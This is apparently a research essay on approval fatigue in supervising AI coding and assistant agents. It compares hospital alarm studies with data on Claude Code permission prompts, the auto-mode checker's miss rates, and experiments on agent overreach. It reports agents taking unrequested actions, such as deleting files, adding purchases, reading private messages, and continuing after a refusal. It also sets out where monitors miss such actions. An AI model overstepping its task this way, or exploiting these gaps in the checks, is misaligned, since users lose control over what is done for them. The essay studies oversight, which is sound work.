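The evidence against desensitisation is weaker than the evidence for overload. Six reminders are few, and clinicians who typically received more than 4,000 a year may already have been tired of reminders before these six appeared. Desensitisation could also explain why clinicians accept fewer repeated reminders, although Ancker and colleagues counted repeats as a source of overload because they usually carry little new information. They also cite an earlier study by Embi and Leonard, in which responses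 to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, perhaps because their patients had more complex illnesses. This result fits poorly with overload as an explanation. No one checked whether the dismissals were mistakes. After dismissing a reminder once, clinicians dismissed later repeats for the same patient 88% of the time, which could be inattention or consistency.

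If overload is also the main problem for people who supervise agents, ten questionable edits in one task would wear them down more than ten spread over ten weeks.

### The cry-wolf effect

People may also respond less to alarms because past alarms were false, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports a test of this effect in 138 students who had to answer alarms while doing a demanding task. Across conditions, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded about as often as they expected alarms to be true, which is called probability matching. The rest followed an all-or-none strategy.

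Suppose that 100 alarms sound alike and 25 of them are true. Someone who matches their response rate to the share of true alarms answers 25 at random, catching about 6 true alarms and wasting about 19 responses on false ones. Answering every alarm would catch all 25 true ones but waste 75 responses, while answering none would waste no responses but miss all 25. Matching is a mixture of these two policies, so it can never beat the better one. If missing a true alarm is more than three times as bad as wasting a response, the best policy is to answer every alarm, and if it is less than three times as bad, to answer none.

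This person responds to 25% of the true alarms and 25% of the false ones, so their sensitivity is zero. On a ward where 1% of alarms are actionable, someone doing the same would miss 99% of the actionable ones. The Philadelphia nurses did far better because they knew more than how often past alarms had been actionable, including the type of alarm and details about the patient. Probability matching is therefore more likely when people can't tell one alarm from another or no longer try to, as may happen to a supervisor with approval fatigue.

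### False alarms compared with misses

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared the harm done by false alarms with that done by misses. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. A quarter of the students worked alone, and the others had an automated aid that was supposed to alert them each time the gauge left its safe range. The researchers told the students whether the aid was reliable and, if not, which kind of mistake it made.

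| Type of aid | Failures announced (of 40) | False alarms (in 40 trials without failure) | Seconds to report an announced failure | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 (same trials, no announcement) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 1.69 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 0.37 | 2.61 |

Students using the aid that gave false alarms took about four times as long to report an announced failure as students using the perfect aid, and longer than students with no aid. They still reported 93% of the failures it announced, so they were not ignoring it. The delay suggests that they checked the gauge first, yet they accepted 35% of the false alarms.

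The false alarms also hurt the students' performance when the aid was silent. This aid never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. But they followed the target less accurately than students with the perfect aid, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, in Meyer's terms. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms easily and may come to distrust the whole system because of them.

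Missed failures reduced only the students' reliance on the aid. Students whose aid missed most failures watched the gauge more and followed the target less well, but they responded to its few announcements as quickly as if it had been perfect. Each group had only eight people, and the researchers excluded one from the group whose aid often missed failures, so small differences between groups mean little.

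The experiment fits the expectation that unannounced oversteps, which are more like misses, mainly make supervisors rely less on the agent's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. It also suggests that adding permission prompts after an overstep could do more damage than the overstep itself if most of the prompts turn out to be unnecessary, because unnecessary prompts are more like false alarms.

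However, these students had advantages that most supervisors lack. They had only one gauge to check, knew that the aid would miss failures, and learned after every trial whether they had been right. They caught 95% of the failures their aid missed, whereas the operators in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation overlooked many.

### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

A high rate of false alarms does not always make people neglect the true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied radar records from five control centres around 497 automatic warnings that two aircraft might come too close. Of these warnings, 47% were false, close to the 44% (32 of 72 announcements) in the students' false-alarm group.

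Wickens and colleagues found no sign that controllers had been learning to ignore the warnings. Controllers at centres with more false warnings did not respond to true ones less often or more slowly, and aircraft did not come too close to each other more often at those centres. The controllers had often acted before the warning sounded.

This early action probably explains much of the result. Controllers watch the aircraft on radar themselves, so the warning is a second check, whereas a nurse outside the room depends on the monitor. For the same reason, someone who follows an agent's changes as it works may be less vulnerable to bad prompts than someone who looks only when the agent asks.

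The comparison covered only five centres, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect. The centres with the most false warnings may also have differed in other ways. Some other systems are much less accurate. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route control were nuisance alerts. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of 315 conflict warnings from a West African system to be false. Controllers who respond well when half of their warnings are true might not respond well when almost all are false.

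### Cutting the number of alarms

Hospitals can make their monitors much quieter. On one children's ward in Paine and colleagues' review, alarms fell from 180 to 40 per patient per day after staff widened alarm limits, added delays, changed electrodes daily and took patients off monitors sooner. The ward reported no missed emergencies. But in a randomised trial in a recovery unit, lowering the blood-oxygen limit from 90% to 85% removed 61% of alarms and made genuine low oxygen lasting more than a minute more common (6% against 2%).

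Recent reviews also report fewer alarms, but they have less evidence about staff attention. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) includes a study in which adjusting heart and breathing alarm limits by 15% cut non-actionable alarms by 43% without compromising safety. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (2026), Ong, Vidanes and colleagues reviewed 13 publications and concluded that programmes to reduce noise and alarms may improve some measures of both. They found little direct evidence on whether staff watched patients better or whether the improvements lasted.

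Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, measured responses to monitor alarms before and after two intensive care units in Israel let nurses set the alarm limits. In the children's unit, the share of alarms that got any visible response rose from 65% to 69%, a difference that could easily be chance. In the adult unit, it fell from 64% to 45% according to the detailed results, but the paper's abstract says it stayed at 50%.

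The share of staff who said their sensitivity to alarms declined over time also rose, from 17% to 30% in the children's unit and from 29% to 43% in the adult unit. The surveys had only 10 to 21 respondents per unit, and Ron and colleagues think the training may have made people more aware of the problem. Their study focused on staff behavior and opinions rather than on reducing alarms, so it can't show whether a quieter unit makes people more attentive.

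In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026), nurses who received a reminder tool had fewer repeated alarms and responded faster afterwards. They could have responded faster because there were fewer alarms or because of the reminder itself.

*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (2025) reports a randomised trial on wards that heavily used alarms that sound when a patient starts to get up. Reducing their use was no worse than usual care by the trial's preset standard, but the result for removing them completely was uncertain. The trial's main measure was the rate of falls, not how staff responded to the remaining alarms.

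*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review, found clear cases of disuse, in which people had deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because they knew from experience that the alarms exhausted nurses.

Others leave the alerts on but expect nothing from them. One person interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said of the hospital's ineffective alerts, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved". A survey that asked only about tiredness would wrongly count this person as unaffected, as it would a supervisor who had stopped reading an agent's prompts.

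### A small fault is not a false alarm

A nurse who ignores an alarm from a loose electrode is usually right about that alarm, but the habit may carry over to an alarm that matters. Ignoring an agent's unrequested edit is a different error, because the edit is a real fault, even if a small one. The edit stays in place unless someone reverses it, and so do the permissions that allowed it.

Some alarms that need no action are accurate, such as one for a brief dip in blood oxygen from which the patient recovers without help. The reminders sent to clinicians are more like minor overreach. Many pointed to a real but small omission, such as an overdue test, yet the typical clinician dismissed about four in five, so being correct was evidently not enough for a reminder to hold people's attention.

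But those clinicians saw a reminder, so the hospital research applies more directly to the prompts and warnings that people add around an agent than to oversteps the agent does not report.

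## Permission prompts in Claude Code

For most of its history, Anthropic's Claude Code repeatedly interrupted its users with permission prompts for harmless actions, much as a bedside monitor interrupts a nurse with alarms for harmless events. A nurse can leave an alarm ringing, but Claude Code waits until the user answers, so the quickest way to dismiss a prompt is to approve it.

### How per-action approval works

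In Manual mode, Claude Code stops to ask the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation on *permission modes*. A shell command is a line of text that tells the computer to do something, from listing a folder to deleting it. The user reads the command and allows it, refuses it or clicks "don't ask again".

Manual mode was the default until August 2026. Anthropic's March 2026 post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, calls it "purposefully conservative". Its prompts come before any damage and go to the person who knows what the task was meant to include. However, that person can't give the agent a large task and walk away.

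The other drawback is approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. Users who wanted fewer prompts could run the agent in a sandbox, which limits what it can access but has to be configured, or turn the prompts off, which left them without protection.

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced that month, hands the decision to a second AI model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the checker to approve an action, and the results of earlier actions because they might contain hostile instructions. A quick first stage lets most actions through, and a slower second stage reasons about the rest. When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a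 row, or twenty in a session, the user starts getting prompts again.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026, and published its evidence in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the main experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the research vendor running the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

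The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode did equally well however long the session had lasted.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses. If all the testers had done as well as those who saw the command early, they would have caught about 179 commands and still approved about 874. They may have already had the habit of clicking "approve" from their own work, not understood the command, or not cared what happened to a test environment.

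The kind of decline is also unclear, because Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Users of the real product refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers wrongly blocked 3% of harmless commands throughout, their sensitivity (their ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones) fell from 0.93 to 0.24, which would indicate exhaustion. But if their wrongful block rate fell from 3% to 0.5% over the session, their sensitivity stayed at 0.93 and they only raised their threshold for blocking, which would indicate habituation.

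### What a tired reviewer adds to a good filter

Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode had allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the checker together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The checker alone stopped 89.0%, so the testers would have added about 0.6 percentage points.

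The testers added so little partly because they tended to catch the same commands as the checker. If their misses had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, but they refused 6. Perhaps the commands it allowed were subtler and harder for everyone to catch. A second reviewer is useful mainly when it makes different mistakes from the first, but the testers missed most of what the checker missed, as well as many commands that it caught.

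Those 6 catches would also take a lot of work. If each session contained 50 prompts, the testers would have had to answer 52,650 of them, or nearly 8,800 for each dangerous command that the checker would have missed. The number of prompts per dangerous command would be much higher in ordinary work, where most sessions contain no such command.

So a tired person who must still approve every action after a good filter has checked it adds almost no safety. A reviewer who saw only a few doubtful cases might read them properly and so still be useful. Auto mode goes partway towards this by returning to the user after repeated blocks. The experiment did not test that arrangement. Its testers reviewed actions that no filter had screened, and people who know that a filter has already approved something might well look at it less carefully.

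### Problems with the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and was about to change its default when it published these numbers. It did not say which dangerous commands it used or how many different ones there were. If there were only a few, the checker's 89% catch rate depends heavily on which ones Anthropic chose. In a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison accepted that constant confirmations do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through.

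The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Several people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they check less when little is at stake, so the 13.6% may be too low for a programmer with months of work at risk. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though, which should have made them more careful. I don't expect the true figure to be close to 89%, but nobody has measured it.

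Boredom or tiredness from the coding itself could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because testers who had answered 50 prompts had also been working longer. The late group may also have contained more people who click quickly, since they get through more prompts. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some testers many prompts and others few over the same length of time.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

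These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety system flags. Suppose 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 auto mode sessions each include 6 with serious harm, all of which the system flags. If it flags 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm is 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes are equally safe.

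The main limitation for studying overreach is that the testers had not seen the agent overstep before the dangerous command. It had been asking their permission for ordinary work. Their misses therefore show what can happen to people who are asked too often, which is a different experience from supervising an agent that has been editing extra files without asking.

### Users who stop reading the prompts

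By August, the share of permission prompts that users approved had risen from 93% to 97%, according to Anthropic. An approval rate can't show carelessness by itself, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the actions were fine. The rise could mean that the agent had improved. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against reading repeated approval as trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving.

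Users' settings are better evidence, because people change them on purpose. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed altogether.

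These people still use the agent but check much less of what it does. They may have sensibly judged that their work is low-risk or that they could recover it from a backup, but a rule written for one harmless command also covers later ones that nobody has considered. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, makes this objection to "always allow" rules, which reduce fatigue by quietly widening what the agent may do.

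*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompting, and in 31, the prompts gave users too little information. In one case, the agent asked to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine, but the prompt didn't indicate what the file does. These reports can't be used to estimate the risk of bypassing prompts, because nobody counted the sessions in which it did no harm.

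Refusing may also seem pointless. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, but the agent carried on using another approach, and the person could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

### Why plans get more attention

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently don't approve everything they are shown. A plan appears once and describes in ordinary language what the user will get, while a command appears in the middle of the work and may be hard to read.

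Attention is probably only part of the explanation. Plans may also need changing more often than commands do, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a better one.

A survey of 203 developers gives separate evidence that care in one kind of review does not carry over to another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked how often people approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to skip close review for four of the seven types, including destructive commands.

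Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. That adjustment may not fully account for heavy users both hearing about more problems and approving more prompts, and the answers are self-reported.

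About half of the developers (51%) said they step in when the agent has changed more than they requested. Of these developers, 59% wanted the agent to check in when it departs from the plan, compared with 34% of the others. This supports the idea that oversteps lead people to ask for more prompts, although a one-time survey can't show which came first.

Reviewing a plan can settle what the agent may do, but somebody or something still has to notice when the agent departs from it.

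### More automatic approval and more interruptions

An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), gives a more hopeful account of users who stop approving each action. It found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.

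Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. New users approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, experienced users are still supervising, and some of the bypassed prompts in the August figures are theirs.

The data fit other explanations as well. The company acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The two averages may also reflect different people, some of whom approve everything while others interrupt often. The most experienced group is also unusual, because the study covered accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was starting about five a day. That group excludes people who disliked the agent and stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

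Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that they were often steering the agent. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the "excessive" cases may have been overreach, but the categories do not list overreach separately.

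A user who sees the agent heading in the wrong direction can interrupt it and save most of an hour's work, but a deletion is over before anyone can stop it. Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who gave their agents more autonomy more often approved actions without close review. They were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access, so they did not seem to make up for the looser approval. Experienced users probably steer their agents more actively, but it is unknown whether they catch more serious oversteps, because the February study did not measure what they missed.

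### What the automated checker misses

The case for replacing a tired reviewer with auto mode depends on how well auto mode performs. Clearly dangerous commands are the easiest for it to catch. Overreach is harder to recognise because the action usually looks like a reasonable step towards the user's goal. In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 overreaching actions from its employees' real sessions, and it missed 17% of them. Because the sample was so small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

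In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the checker treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Careless approvals may therefore weaken the automated checker as well.

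Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on tasks with unclear limits. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode with 128 requests written so that the goal was clear but the permitted targets or the acceptable risk were not. Auto mode missed 81% of the out-of-scope actions, partly because more than a third of all actions that changed something never reached the checker. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) repeated the test on a newer version in November.

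| Test of auto mode | Bad actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: real oversteps and ordinary staff sessions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, April: unclear limits, only actions the checker saw | 70% | 32% |
| Anthropic, August: clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues, November: unclear limits | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, November: same actions, limits written out | 8% | 2% |

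In the November test with unclear limits, the checker's sensitivity works out at 0.24, so it could barely tell permitted actions from forbidden ones. That figure is rough, because the test included only 24 forbidden actions and repeated runs on them gave 13, 10 and 16 misses. But sensitivity rose sharply, to about 3.5, after the researchers wrote out the limits.

The reason is that the checker usually lacked the information it needed. Across the three products that Yang and colleagues tested, 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. When the agents started over with the limits written into their instructions, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. However, these limits came from the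 benchmark's answer key, and real users would leave some out.

The person who made the request knows whose files they meant, while the checker has to guess. Anthropic's testers didn't have this advantage, because they were working on someone else's project and the commands were obviously dangerous. An attentive owner might catch many more of the checker's misses than 6 in 116 if the prompt showed whose files were about to be deleted. Asking the owner for the limits once, at the planning stage, may be easier still, because people are more inclined to read then.

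Some harm is invisible both to a person reading the permission prompt and to auto mode's checker, because the command itself looks innocent. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ordinary requests to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks under auto mode and 71.6% with no approval. The researchers used other companies' models in place of Claude, both as agent and as checker, so the figures describe auto mode's design more than the product people use. When they ran each command in a disposable copy of the project and gave the checker a report of its effects, harm fell to 6.9%.

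Auto mode often misses minor overreach because its checker does not review edits to files inside the project folder. It skips them because users can inspect and undo them later with version control, which keeps earlier copies. Manual mode would prompt the user before an unrequested change to an extra file, but in auto mode the user finds out only by reading the list of changes afterwards.

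## A simulated day with seven unrequested actions

Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command among ordinary requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, showed people an agent that repeatedly went beyond its task. In August 2026, 113 people supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which the task did not require. Most of those seven were minor oversteps, such as adding $12 of travel insurance that nobody had requested.

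### Three ways of giving permission

The participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. The assistant sorted their inbox and calendar in the morning, got them to the airport in the afternoon and finished their trip plans in the evening. Each action came with a plain-language description that included the data, recipient or amount involved.

One group of 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions. For a second group of 44, an AI model had already reviewed the actions, approving eight and referring ten to the participant. A third group of 35 first set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. For each category, they chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act. The assistant carried out five requested actions outside these categories, such as looking up the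 travel time to the airport, without asking.

| | Approve every action | Model refers some | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved, of what people were shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked, of all that occurred | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who approved every action and 14.5 points less than those with the reviewing model. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

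Yan assigned people to the groups at random at first but later recruited more for the standing-rules group alone, and 19 of its 35 members joined that way. The gaps were larger without those 19 (25.0 and 19.0 points), so the late recruits don't explain the result, but that comparison includes only 16 people with standing rules.

The people who approved every action could tell required actions from oversteps fairly well. They wrongly blocked about 6% of the required actions, and their sensitivity was 1.8. In the second group, the model referred ten actions, including all seven oversteps, but the people it consulted approved almost half of the oversteps. If the model had refused those ten actions instead, it would have prevented every overstep, but the user would also have lost the ride to the airport and two requested deletions.

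### Why helpful extras get through

Approval varied widely between actions. The table lists the actions in the order they came up, except that some participants saw the bank request before the timesheet.

| Unrequested action | Approve every action | Model refers some | Standing rules, where the rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
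| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
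| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |

The airport call cost nothing and helped with a trip the user was already taking, so people had little reason to refuse it. The public post did not help with the trip and revealed to strangers that the user would be away from home. Without the airport call, the overall approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, and the three designs rank in the same order.

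People can welcome something they didn't request, and someone who wants the flight confirmed isn't wrong to say yes. Yan still counts the call as overreach because the label depends only on the assigned task. Yan is the paper's only author, and another researcher might have treated the call as part of getting someone to a flight.

But the approvals did not always match what people had said they wanted. Before the day began, participants said how an assistant should handle similar cases, such as buying an optional add-on that the user hadn't asked for. In the standing-rules group, 56 prompts concerned something the participant had said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or been careless. At the end, everyone marked each completed action as fine or not what they wanted. Those answers would help to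 show which explanation is right, but the paper does not report them.

People also approve extras because they believe the task needs them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), about 200 people decided what personal data an imagined assistant could share with services such as a travel-booking tool. Some requests included data that the tool did not need. Participants shared 78% of this unneeded data when they thought the tool needed it, and 38% when they recognised that it did not.

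Good writing can also distract people from an overstep. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, asked 300 people to draft a message and then compare it with an agent's version, which gave away sensitive information. In one scenario, the agent answered a mother's question about her child's work by revealing confidential business. Nearly half of the participants (48%) preferred the agent's version or thought both were good, and many judged it on tone or wording. Based on how participants later rated the harm, their choices raised harmful disclosure from 15.7% in their own drafts to as much as 55.0%. The survey had not mentioned privacy before they chose, so most were probably not looking for leaks.

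Reviewers may notice more when their job is to judge scope. In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 annotators assessed 8,000 responses from agents that could offer help unasked. They rejected 312 well-timed actions that the agents had carried out, and marked 238 of these (76%) as excessive. One agent had permission to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers", but it added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, and the annotator marked it down. A user deciding whether to click "allow" might have found the longer message more helpful.

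The 76% covers only actions that the annotators had already rejected, so it is not comparable with Yan's approval rates. Still, a prompt worded "Did you request this?" might get more refusals than one worded "Allow?", and researchers could easily test that in an experiment.

### Rules that left the decision open

Standing rules ought to help with tempting extras if they settle the matter in advance. Someone who has already decided that the assistant may never read private messages does not have to judge in the evening whether a plausible reason justifies it. But participants mostly left the decision for later. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for every rule.

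"Ask" was a sensible choice for spending, sending and deleting, since each category contained both requested and unrequested actions. A ban on spending would have stopped the airport ride along with the lounge pass. Both actions involving private information were overreach, yet 23 people chose "ask" for that category and only 10 chose "never". If all 35 had chosen "never", the group would have blocked 54% of all overreach instead of 40%, without blocking any more of the requested work. The participants could not have known this when they set their rules.

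The larger problem was that people approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that the "ask" rules prompted them about. Another 15 unrequested actions ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31. If the group with rules had approved each action as often as the people without rules did, it would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than the people without rules did.

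Some of the difference in approval rates arises because people who firmly opposed an action could ban it in advance, so those who saw the prompts were more willing to approve. But even counting everyone, 60% of all overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% and 46% in the other two.

Yan's experiment does not show why people with rules said yes more often. One conjecture, which the paper does not test directly, is that setting rules makes people feel already protected, so they examine each prompt less carefully. Participants' ratings of how much in control they felt don't support this, since they were high in all three groups with no reliable difference between them. However, a single rating at the end of the session could easily miss such an effect. Another untested possibility is that people who had chosen "ask me first" were reassured when the assistant did as they had told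 it. An experimenter could test the first idea by showing everyone the same prompts but letting only half the participants set the rules that produced them.

People do care whether an agent asks them before acting. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 30 people read logs of an agent's work over a week and imagined that they were its user. In one scenario, the user insists on approving every review session for a language class. The agent asks on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session and a reminder without asking. Both are correct and conflict with nothing. Across the logs, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent stopped following the user's wishes about when to ask, and rose by only 1.27 when it started following them again.

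In 68% of comparisons where the user required approval, participants chose an agent that asked first but did incomplete work over one that did everything without asking. So "ask" may reflect a wish to be consulted more than a readiness to refuse. An agent that asks before taking each extra action could keep its user's trust and still get most of these actions approved, while one that takes the same actions without asking would lose trust quickly. Participants only read about these agents, so their ratings do not show whether lower trust would have led them to catch more oversteps.

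Narrower rules might be easier to commit to. In the study by Wu, Yang and colleagues, participants gave a permanent answer to about 45% of data requests (34% "always" and 11% "never"), whereas only 19% of the rules in Yan's study settled anything. Deciding in advance whether to share one kind of data for one purpose is easier than setting a rule for all spending. But more detailed rules would take longer to set, and Yan's participants already spent about half a minute on their four rules, which used up most of the time the rules saved them during the day.

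A real product would also need a way to determine which rule applies to each action. Yan did this by hand for the experiment and separately tested whether an AI model could do it. In a simulation with 120 tools, the model failed to stop 14% of the actions that a "never" rule should have blocked, and stopped 4% of the actions it should have let through.

### Fewer prompts, but no more overreach blocked

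People who saw fewer prompts did not block more overreach, as they should have if approval fatigue were the main reason for the approvals. The reviewing model cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, but the share of overreach blocked was 53.9% with the model and 59.6% without it. A difference that small could be chance, but it is in the opposite direction from what fatigue would produce.

The people with the model did not rush either. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds in the group that approved every action, although their cases were harder. They also had more reason to be suspicious, because seven of their ten prompts concerned overreach and Yan had told them that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of.

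This is evidence against the simple idea that every prompt uses up a little attention, but not against fatigue over longer periods, since the session took only about 11 minutes. Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands least often after 50 or more prompts, and Yan's participants saw far fewer. Participants may also have been less careful because they knew a model had screened the actions, which would have cancelled any benefit from the shorter list.

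The approval rates may not carry over to ordinary use. Participants had no money or private data at risk, which probably made it easier to approve actions. But seven oversteps in 18 actions are easy to notice, and people may approve a larger share when oversteps are rarer. The study had no formal ethics review because Yan had no institution to provide one. Participants gave informed consent and the simulation touched no real accounts, so this has little bearing on the figures. Yan registered the main analyses in advance and reports that two predictions failed. The rules did not reliably save time compared with approving every action, and they did not match people's earlier preferences better than the reviewing model did.

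### Whether one approval leads to the next

Participants encountered seven oversteps by the same assistant in one session, so the experiment might have shown whether people become stricter or more lenient as they continue. Yan does not report how approvals changed over the day or whether approving one overstep made people more likely to approve the next.

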